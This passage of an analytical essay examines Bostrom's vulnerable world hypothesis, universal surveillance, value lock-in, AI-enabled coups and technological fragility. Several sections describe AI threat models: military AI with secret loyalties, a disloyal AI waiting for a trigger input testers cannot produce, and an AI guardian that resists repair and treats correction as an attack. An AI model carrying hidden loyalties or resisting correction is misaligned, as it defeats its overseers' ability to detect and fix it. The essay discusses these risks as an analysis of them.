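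Once a defence has been invented, it still has to be deployed. An attacker has to release a virus only once, in one place, while the defenders may have to deliver a vaccine to billions of people. Research on defence can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One study of one field doesn't show that defences will always lag, and the report treats how to shift the balance as an open question. Nuclear explosions are a harder case because there may be no affordable protection against them at all. If so, nuclear weapons that were easy to make could leave the world permanently vulnerable.

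### How many people would use it?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million (over 8,000 people worldwide) would destroy a city if it were easy and no punishment could deter them. His estimate is a guess, and research on terrorists gives some reason to doubt it.

In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) asks who would press a "doomsday button" that killed everyone. Such a person would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead. This rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and live in it afterwards. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Torres (2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity.

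Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, add that a group needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for the end of the world. The most plausible, in their view, are the belief that a new world will follow the destruction of this one, extreme forms of environmentalism, and the philosophical view that ending all life would be a kindness because it would end suffering. Even groups with such ambitions have lacked the means. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a machine to cause earthquakes, but its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed thirteen people. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe in the near to medium term.

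Kallenborn and Ackerman's reassurance depends heavily on the task being difficult, but the first premise assumes that it won't be. If one person could do it alone, nobody would need to recruit a group, and they themselves think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would choose to exterminate humanity. Devastation also falls short of extinction, so somebody who destroys a city might want money or revenge without wanting to kill everyone. Torres thinks that the two teenagers who murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999 would probably have pressed the button.

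Reducing the number of such people would help less than one might expect. Bostrom gives 5–10% as a plausible reduction in risk from halving this apocalyptic residual. Suppose nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and the number is equally likely to fall in any of six tenfold ranges, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100. Halving the residual then makes a difference only if the number needed lies between half the residual's original size and its full size. The chance of that is about 5%, or 10% with three ranges instead of six.

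### Do targeted measures suffice?

The history of nuclear weapons is the best argument for narrower measures. Only nine states have the bomb, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has had one. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, believed that a crude bomb needed little more than plutonium oxide powder, high explosives and some items from a hardware store. Nielsen, who recounts this, points out that nobody knows an easy way to make the powder, and that governments control its distribution. They did not have to monitor hardware stores or put cameras in people's homes to do so.

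Something similar could work for biology. Bostrom suggests running background checks on laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that people don't need their own machines. Proposals for AI nonproliferation are also based on limiting who can obtain a dangerous technology.

But such limits work only if the weapon requires something scarce. Governments could not have controlled glass, metal and batteries. Secrecy fails when other scientists rediscover the idea, and the threat of punishment doesn't deter people who don't mind dying. If rules differ between countries, an attacker can look for the country with the laxest ones. Targeted measures can still gain several years if a new technology at first needs rare equipment and skills, and Bostrom recommends starting with such measures. The fourth premise is therefore true of only some possible technologies,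 and nobody knows whether one of those would come first.

### Can the system wait until the danger is visible?

Governments could instead wait and build the system only if somebody finds a black ball. They would then know what to look for, and they might never have to build it.

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to respond. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Reliable worldwide surveillance would take years to build, and persuading governments to cooperate could take decades. During the Cold War, people widely accepted that a nuclear war could happen at any moment, yet the world spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear arms and achieved only limited disarmament. Governments do sometimes act in time, as when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone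 layer.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes a way to get the warning earlier. He objects that invention is not a blind draw from an urn, because each technology builds on others. Researchers could therefore map which technologies are possible and how they depend on one another, identify the black balls and avoid developing them. A rough map might well be useful, for example by showing which lines of research make enriching uranium easier. A detailed map would itself be dangerous. Taylor refused to describe his simplest design, but Nielsen reports that a physicist worked it out after reading the little he did say.

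Bostrom's compromise is to build the surveillance system early and leave most of it switched off. He concedes that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on for its own purposes, but argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one during a panic. Even so, a standby system would have to work almost perfectly the first time anyone used it at full scale.

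### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates universal surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison where an unseen guard could watch any inmate. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places that have enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both AI and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of how people might use such a system.

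If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, he writes, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. In 2019, when he published the paper, covering the 7.7 billion people then alive would have taken about 1.2% of world GDP, which was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates. The claim was true only at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. That measure put world GDP at roughly $135 trillion and the cost at about 0.8% of it, but it suits the wages of local officers better than the price of cameras and chips, which cost about the same everywhere. Growth and inflation have since raised world GDP at market rates to more than $112 trillion. Covering 8 billion people would cost $1.12 trillion a year, so the claim now holds on either measure.

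The $140 is an assumption, however, and Bostrom does not estimate what the system would cost. He adds that it might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But to achieve that saving, police would have to use it for much more than preventing mass destruction, which is the expansion opponents fear.

### What a very accurate detector would miss

Suppose that one person in a million is a plotter, and that the AI makes the wrong judgement 0.1% of the time, about plotters and innocent people alike. For a world of 8 billion, the results are:

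| | Plotters | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7,992 | about 8 million |
| Not flagged | 8 | about 7.99 billion |

Only about one in a thousand of the people the detector flags is a plotter. Bostrom suggests that, after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Jailing everyone this detector flags would mean jailing about a thousand. To bring that down to a hundred, the detector would have to flag only 0.01% of innocent people.

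Most false alarms in the Panopticon would lead to a few questions rather than prison. If the AI judged everyone once a day, the average person would have a false alarm about every three years. At ten minutes each, the resulting 8 million alarms a day would take about 167,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, which is a large but feasible police force.

Missing eight plotters is more serious, but how serious depends on the weapon. If each destroyed a city of 10 million people, 80 million would die, or 1% of humanity. That would be appalling, but well short of Bostrom's 15% unless it happened year after year. If each could release a pathogen that killed billions, one plotter would be enough to exceed 15%. The chance of catching all 8,000 is about 1 in 3,000. For a 99% chance of catching them all, the detector could miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000.

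A second check can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Suppose a human officer is as accurate as the AI and makes mistakes independently of it. If the police act only when both agree, they wrongly suspect about 8,000 people instead of 8 million, but the number of missed plotters rises to 16. If they act when either raises an alarm, they will probably miss no plotters but wrongly suspect 16 million people. Repeated checks over the weeks of a plot would also catch more plotters, as long as the errors are random, but some errors will not be random if plotters can study the system and learn what it misses.

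Total control could also increase the number of plotters. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence about how people become terrorists, but if living under surveillance doubled the number of plotters, the same detector would miss 16 instead of 8.

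### Bostrom's own caveats

Bostrom discusses arguments for and against the Panopticon, but writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He covers the drawbacks only briefly because he considers them already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are weak. Readers still often think he is recommending the Panopticon. His summary encourages this reading, because he writes there that a general ability to handle inventions like easy nukes would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

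He lists serious dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. People who thought everything they did was recorded might become guarded and conventional. A world government would reduce useful competition between states and create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In a footnote he imagines a regime with AI police and robot workers, which could kill much of its own population without fearing a revolt or an economic collapse, though he thinks it would often have less reason to do so.

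His argument also supports only a narrow power to prevent acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes and to settle the most dangerous disputes between states. One possible safeguard he mentions is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before anyone can use the system.

Nielsen asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect people's freedoms as well as prevent catastrophe. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the American National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. As he acknowledges, though, Apple has no power of life and death over its customers, whereas the officers in the Panopticon would come much closer to having it.

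### Torres's case for a friendly superintelligence

If human officials can't be trusted with this power, perhaps a machine could be. The book chapter *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (Torres, 2019) argues that new technologies are giving individuals and small groups unprecedented power to do harm. Some scholars therefore want states to monitor their citizens more closely. But the same technologies also weaken states' ability to enforce the law, so governments may be unable to protect people. Torres concludes that the only solution that currently looks plausible is a "supersingleton", a world order run by a friendly superintelligence under a "post-singularity social contract".

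The claim that states are losing their power to enforce the law is doubtful. Cameras, data storage and AI help governments too, and Bostrom sees a strong trend towards more state control over what people do in the physical world. He thinks a state making full use of existing technology could already deal with a considerable share of Type 1 dangers. If he is right, superintelligence is not the only option, though the alternative is the Panopticon.

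The larger difficulty is making the superintelligence friendly. In 2016 Torres agreed with experts who called superintelligence the greatest long-term threat to human survival, because it might destroy humanity in pursuit of almost any goal. That view is consistent with the later argument, which Torres presents as a new reason to prioritise the problem of controlling such a machine. But the argument gives no reason to think that anyone will solve that problem, or do so before the dangerous weapons arrive. People would also find it hard to hold the machine to its social contract, because it could think much faster than they do. Torres cites Yudkowsky's calculation that a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

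Trying to build the supersingleton could itself cause a catastrophe. Bostrom warns that developers racing towards superintelligence may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing to a rival who will take greater risks. He classes this as a Type 2a vulnerability, and the remedy for that type is effective global governance. The world would therefore need strong global governance before it could safely build the supersingleton, which is meant to provide that governance.

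## Lock-in: when the protecting system can no longer be changed

Torres's supersingleton would rule under a social contract that people might have no means of enforcing. Any protector with total control would raise the same problem. A system strong enough to stop every catastrophe would probably also be strong enough to stop anyone from correcting a mistaken aim its founders had given it.

### What lock-in means

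Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a particular moment if it was notably uncertain beforehand and only a much smaller set of outcomes has a real chance afterwards. These probabilities are the ones an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, while still being unable to foresee chance events such as the weather. They are most concerned about values. In a global value lock-in, every powerful actor ends up with values from a narrow range, and none is at all likely to adopt others for millions of years.

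In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes every existential catastrophe as humanity getting locked into a bad set of futures, through extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia. He defines lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change", a definition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote.

That definition doesn't specify who must be unable to make the change. Suppose a dictator could easily dismantle his police state but never will. The police state may not be locked in by Ord's test, because he could end it, but it is locked in by the predictive test, because an observer could tell that he won't. The paper proposing the predictive test acknowledges that it also has a drawback, which is that it doesn't distinguish a hasty decision to fix the world's values from the settled opinion of a society that has reflected for centuries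 and would still listen to a new argument.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp line between the two. An outcome is path dependent if it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. Such an outcome may still be easy to reverse. Swedes drove on the left for historical reasons until their government moved everyone to the right one morning in 1967. Stability alone is also not enough for lock-in. The Sun will keep rising for billions of years, but that isn't locked in, because it never depended on any event in human history.

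Extinction is one kind of lock-in, but lock-in can also happen with everyone alive, and even with nobody in charge. For example, if many independent groups set off to settle distant parts of space, worldwide coordination might become permanently impossible.

### Preserving the goal

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to lock in almost any set of values. They need to show that an institution could preserve a goal exactly, that its AI agents would keep pursuing it, and that nobody could overthrow the institution.

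Once an institution's founders die, nobody can ask them about cases their writings don't cover. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of genetic engineering, for example. An institution with AGI could store an entire artificial mind that had discussed the founders' wishes with them at length, and consult it about new cases.

Stored data can decay, and computers make occasional errors. The simplest digital error correction is to keep several copies and use the majority answer. Suppose each copy has a chance p = 1% of being wrong, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of 3p² − 2p³, or about 1 in 3,400. In the last column of the table, a tenth of each copy's errors come from a flaw that makes every copy wrong at once.

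| Copies voting | Wrong majority, all errors independent | Wrong majority, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

When the errors are independent, each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate roughly thirtyfold. Real systems use more efficient codes. Protecting a long calculation takes little extra hardware, because the amount grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. But when some errors are shared, the rate can't fall below 1 in 1,000 however many copies vote. Voting also raises the error rate if each copy is wrong more than half the time. If eleven copies each have a 60% chance of getting a hard question wrong, the majority will be wrong 75% of the time.

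Shared errors have caused engineering failures before. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket carried two guidance computers so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same software and failed on the same calculation within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight.

Keeping copies on different continents protects an institution from local disasters but does not correct a mistake in its goal. If the original guardian counts peaceful protest as preparation for war, ten thousand perfect copies will all vote to suppress the protest. Error correction would even preserve the mistake, since a copy that had learnt to distinguish the two would look corrupted and the others would overwrite it.

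### Agents that keep to the goal

Preserving a goal perfectly is useless if the agents carrying it out have other aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that nobody yet knows how to align AGI with its makers' goals. But they argue that lock-in requires only a relatively easy version of the task, because it would be enough to align human-level AI rather than superintelligence. A dominant institution could also ban unaligned competitors, which would give it time to use alignment methods too slow and expensive for a company in a race.

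Agents that start out loyal might still drift from their original goals. Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but an AI that learns can change its values without making any calculation errors. People's values often change when they hear a new argument, and an AI whose goals aren't separate from the rest of its thinking might change in the same way. The concepts in its goals may also shift. An agent ordered to protect "humans" would have to decide who counts as human if people began to merge with machines.

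Their main remedy is for the institution to settle hard cases by starting a fresh copy of the founding mind, which has had no time to drift, and telling it only what it needs to know. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on the American constitution. For everyday work, the institution could reset agents often and have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones.

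The founding mind would still depend on whoever briefed it. After 300 years, it would need a long explanation of how the world had changed, and the order in which it heard the facts might affect its ruling. The institution could brief several copies in different ways and have them compare conclusions. If they still disagreed, a sufficiently cautious institution could avoid the question. It could forbid its agents, and everyone else, to investigate troublesome ideas and, at the extreme, halt philosophy and technology. That would keep the founders' values stable even if they were incoherent, because nobody would be free to discover the incoherence.

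Testing would also have gaps. A disloyal AI might wait for a signal that testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising an agent whenever it meets such an input, and reading its internal computations. As of December 2026, developers can't read those computations reliably.

### An institution nobody can overthrow

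The last step assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power, can make any number of loyal agents, and wants to stay in control. It would not need outsiders' cooperation, so a general strike would not hurt it. Opponents would have to attack, and its agents could outnumber and watch them.

Constant surveillance of every individual would have been far too expensive in 2022. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman put the price of renting computing power probably comparable to a human brain's at about $10 an hour that year. At that price, one AI watcher for each of 8 billion people, day and night, would have cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times today's world GDP. The price would have to fall about 600-fold to bring the total down to 1% of GDP. They estimate that it has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so this would take between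 11 and 36 years if the trend continued.

A dominant institution might need much less. It would have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it or from leaving to found a rival civilisation in space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that it would need to censor ideas, since its essential supporters would be machines that propaganda could not win over. They are less sure about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power were centralised.

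They rate goal preservation and defence against rivals as solid, but are less certain that agents will stay loyal. They are "especially confident" that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could accept complete stagnation. Lasting for trillions of years would require space travel and luck with unknown physics. Setting aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long, and they give at least a 20% probability that such stability is feasible. These claims are about what people could build with AGI, not what they will build.

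Even the claim about millions of years requires a very low chance of drift, and nobody could confirm by testing that the chance was low enough, just as nobody could for the chance of a guardian failing. We can be more confident that an AGI-run institution could last far longer than any human government.

### What ended past tyrannies

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether a totalitarian government could one day rule the world and last. Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but they needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power. They used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. People don't want to change so radically, so their rulers relied on terror.

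In extracts published on Econlib (2005), Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years. Killing inside the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao's death. Caplan asks whether the regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident, and concludes that a regime lasts only if it can choose successors who still believe in it. This is hard while freer countries exist, because the regime has to let future leaders see how people live there in order to keep up, and many of them lose faith.

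AGI could solve the problem of succession for dictators. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who, in the 1950s, could train an AI to imitate his personality closely and then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Leaders might also stop ageing, but this alone may not extend their rule by much, since most dictators lose power in other ways. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would last only about four years longer without ageing.

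Some leaders lose power when their own forces refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days. AI soldiers loyal to their leaders would carry out such orders.

Foreign armies ended both Hitler's rule and the Aztec empire. Foreign countries can also force change without invading. Japan had almost completely given up firearms until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave its government a reason to rearm. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and no neighbours whose prosperity could embarrass it.

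New technology has destabilised governments too, as when printing helped to spread Protestantism. Such disruption would end if civilisation reached technological maturity, the point at which it had made every major invention. A dominant institution might prevent it sooner by adopting or suppressing each invention before its opponents could use it.

Dictators also ruin themselves through bad decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a model in which repression makes losing power worse for the dictator, who then starts to value loyalty above competence and ends up with subordinates who can't prevent disasters. A ruler whose AI agents were both loyal and competent would not have to choose between the two, but the agents would still carry out a disastrous policy if the founding goal required it.

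A dictator who could design people's preferences would not need terror, because the population might sincerely support the regime. MacAskill expects most future minds to be artificial, and thinks parents or governments may eventually be able to choose the values of human children as well. The same technology could slow moral progress in a free society if each generation used it to pass on its own views to the next.

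Caplan (Econlib, 2008) gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he calls the estimate guesswork. At a constant rate, this is about 1 in 200 per century, roughly fifty times the existential risk that Ord attributes to all natural hazards. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers 5% much too high, but it is referring to a regime that never ends, not one that lasts at least a thousand years.

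Caplan fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will become the reason for creating a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. Governments would build an AI guardian for the same kind of reason, and it would remove most of the weaknesses that ended earlier regimes.

### Seizing power with AI

A guardian would be valuable to anyone who could capture it before its instructions became permanent. Plotters in an ordinary coup have to persuade enough soldiers and officials to join or at least stay out of the way. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most officers want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore often take over the radio station early, to convince everyone that they have already won.

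AI could make this persuasion unnecessary. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a very small group might seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The developers of military robots could give them a secret loyalty that no security test detected and that took effect only after an army had deployed them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking until nobody could resist them. Davidson discussed the paper with Filan (2025) in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

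Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties and give several institutions access to the best ones. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A guardian with total control would undo much of this protection, since it would put every critical system under one set of instructions. The people who seized control of it might also be worse than average. MacAskill thinks that people who fight their way to world power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic.

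A world government could become permanent without a plan for permanent rule. Suppose it can secure itself for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power falls at each stage. With a constant 10% risk per stage, the government has a 35% chance of completing ten stages, which would take about 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each time, it has an 81% chance of lasting for ever. The same arithmetic applies to civilisation's survival.

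### A guardian nobody can alter

Now suppose nobody captures the guardian, its founders mean well, and it prevents every global catastrophe, but nobody can ever change it.

A protecting system that can no longer be changed seems to provide existential security, since the risk is low and stays low. As long as the system only prevents catastrophes, people can change their governments, religions and ways of life as often as they like. They already live with limits they can't alter, such as the speed of light, and nobody thinks these destroy humanity's potential. A permanent barrier against engineered plagues could be a welcome addition to those limits.

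But a guardian, unlike a law of physics, has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose the governments of Europe and the United States had installed one in 1790, with orders to prevent the violent collapse of civilised order. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony that is now Haiti began a revolution that won them their freedom. Many of those governments would have seen the revolution as the kind of collapse they meant, and the guardian would have crushed it. Later generations, who saw slavery differently, could not have changed the guardian's orders.

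A much narrower rule, such as "prevent any event that kills more than a billion people", would not remove the difficulty. Suppose that people one day learn to transfer their minds to computers. If the guardian counts each transfer as a death, it will stop the practice from spreading, perhaps for no good reason. If it doesn't, it may let everyone go through a process that kills them and leaves only a convincing copy. Reviving the founding mind would not help, because the founders didn't know the answer either.

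Ord's test depends on what a regime does to humanity's prospects, not simply on how long it lasts. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he writes that a dystopia is an existential catastrophe if entering it cut off almost all of humanity's potential. If it ends and leaves that potential intact, it is only a dark age. An unalterable guardian's rule never ends, so whether it is a catastrophe depends on which futures it rules out. If it prevents only mass killing and judges such cases correctly, it provides security. If it also rules out most of the futures worth having, the catastrophe occurs when the guardian takes power, even if nobody notices until long afterwards.

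Nobody could be sure, when an AI guardian was locked in, that it had the right aims. Whether to accept that uncertainty depends partly on the risk civilisation would face without a guardian. At a constant existential risk of 1 in 6 per century, civilisation would have almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years, so even a guardian with a 50% chance of having the right aims would look attractive. But if the risk started at 1 in 6 and halved every century, civilisation would have a 70% chance of lasting indefinitely without a guardian. To improve on that, the guardian's founders would have to be more than 70% likely to have got everything important right. They would also have to show that a guardian people could correct wouldn't be a better choice, since it would keep much of the protection without making the whole future depend on its first instructions.

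The best argument for permanence is that a society with every option open could also choose a permanent tyranny. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody imposes one, the chance over a thousand years is 63%. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, points out that a free society has to avoid lock-in again and again, whereas a few years under rulers who want lock-in could be enough to bring it about. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore think that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values out for good, and that making some basic human rights permanent might be desirable.

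Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that abandons human dignity or the principles of democracy, though it allows the German people to adopt a new constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AGI-run institutions could similarly resist every source of change except those that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. The argument for permanence supports making some rights very hard to abolish, but not making their enforcer unalterable, because an enforcer that misinterpreted those rights would need to be corrected.

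### Competition and drift

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) objects that MacAskill treats two different processes as one: an immortal power with stable values taking over the world, and competition gradually making the "fittest" values the most common without anyone taking over. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raised a similar doubt, asking whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would keep fighting and evolving, as living things do.

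Karnofsky agrees that competition between societies is the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove, but he gives three reasons it might end. The first society to automate scientific research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months and then dominate everyone else. The major powers might foresee this and divide up space by treaty. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

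Continued competition might not keep the future open either. If hard-working and aggressive minds always won, the galaxy might fill with beings that did little except compete for resources. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as a past example. He thinks only a world government, strong international coordination or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent such a future.

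Hanson's distinction is a good reason not to assume that one power will take over. It is less reassuring about a guardian with total control, which by definition would have no rival able to stop it.

### If alignment remains unsolved

If nobody can give an AI lasting goals, nobody can use one to deliberately lock in human values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the likely alternative is a world under misaligned AI rather than continued ordinary human politics. This assumes that people keep building more capable systems without knowing how to align them, which they could decide not to do. The values of misaligned AI rulers might also drift rather than stay locked in, but humans would still have lost control of the future.

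A guardian could be especially dangerous if its goals were only partly stable. It might resist repair for centuries even as its goals changed enough to make it unsafe. It would treat any attempt to repair it as an attack, so the methods that keep its agents loyal would work against anyone who noticed the problem.

### Would anyone choose it?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody may want an institution they couldn't change if they changed their minds. In a later version of its profile, 80,000 Hours judges totalitarian lock-in not particularly likely, because a regime would have to overcome serious technical problems as well as resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

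Many rulers have tried to make their beliefs permanent. MacAskill mentions the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. But Innocent couldn't stop new rival beliefs from arising, and Protestantism spread across much of Europe about three centuries after the crusade began. With AGI, a ruler with the same ambition might be able to prevent new beliefs from taking hold.

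Well-meaning people could also end up with lock-in without voting for it. If AGI squeezed decades of wars and inventions into a few years, governments might need much stronger controls to keep their citizens alive. Once they had paid for the surveillance and the loyal AI police, keeping them for another century might cost little. Each extension would be easy to defend, since dismantling the system would bring back the dangers it was built to prevent.

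MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. His best guess is that events this century will remove about a third of the present uncertainty (measured as expected variance) about how good the long-term future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Although Caplan puts the risk at 5%, he writes that he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

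## Fragility: how control can make failures rarer and larger

An AI guardian that nobody can alter can still break down. Suppose one has stopped every epidemic for a hundred years. By then few doctors have treated an infectious disease and no hospital keeps spare beds, so the first outbreak the guardian misses may kill more people than all the epidemics it prevented would have. Control can make disasters rarer but larger in this way, though sometimes it only makes them rarer.

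### The fragile world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about dangerous inventions. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that useful inventions could also bring civilisation down, because new technologies tend to depend on older ones and on each other. He suggests that if technology develops indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Preventive policing would not help, because nobody has to intend the collapse.

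Farms once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and a farmer who lost one of these could often get help from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and a distant server that works out how much to water the corn. If the server fails, every farm that uses it has the same problem at once.

In the simplest model, a system works only if all its N parts work. If part i fails with probability F_i, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is

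1 − ∏(1 − F_i) = 1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − F_N)

If a system needs all 100 of its parts to work, and each part independently has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the system has about a 9.5% chance of failing that year. With 1,000 equally reliable parts, the chance is 63%. Real systems have substitutes for some parts, which makes them safer than this, but one failure can also set off others.

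Manheim's hypothesis depends on three assumptions, and he describes what would refute each:

1. **New technology keeps trading resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, such as farming or transport.** This would be false if new technologies in all such systems favoured robustness. Fault-tolerant computing, which spreads work over many machines, arguably improves both.
2. **Growth does not make resources so abundant that robustness becomes cheap.** This would be false if supply outran demand and competition did not use up the surplus.
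3. **Fragility stays hard to see, so some failures come as a surprise.** This would be false if engineers could foresee the failures and add a specific backup for each.

AI might help most with hidden fragility. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that had tried to reduce supply-chain risks discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. An AI with access to every supplier's records could probably have found this in advance. Finding such weaknesses early would weaken the hypothesis, as long as the world did not come to depend on the AI.

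According to Manheim, fragility would cause a collapse only if people had no simpler technology to fall back on, failures spread or shared a cause, and failures were rare enough for systems to grow too complex to repair or replace before one happened. Control can backfire by helping to create the last of these conditions. When small failures are common, engineers find the weak points while the system is still simple. Moderate spending on safety makes failures less frequent without ending them, so the system has longer to grow more complex before one happens.

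Computer networks are a partial counterexample, because they contain many unreliable parts but seldom fail as a whole. Manheim replies that engineers designed them to survive the faults they expected, and that unexpected faults can still bring them down. His mechanism is plausible, but collapse becomes nearly certain only if all his assumptions hold indefinitely, and he doesn't estimate how fast fragility is growing. He thinks the risk in farming is probably not yet critical.

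### Complexity and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar argument about single installations. He called a system complex if its parts can interact in ways its operators don't expect or can't see, and tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly, with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are.

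One of his main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Other instruments made it look as if the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps. About half the core melted.

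Perrow saw a dilemma in running such plants. Unexpected interactions call for people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling calls for central orders that everyone obeys at once. An AI could ease the dilemma by comparing thousands of readings in a second and noticing when they were inconsistent, but it would still rely on the same instruments as the operators.

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. So Perrow was probably wrong that accidents are inevitable on any timescale that matters to one organisation. But carrier crews and air traffic controllers also get daily practice in handling small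 errors, and a guardian that prevented nearly all errors would take that practice away.

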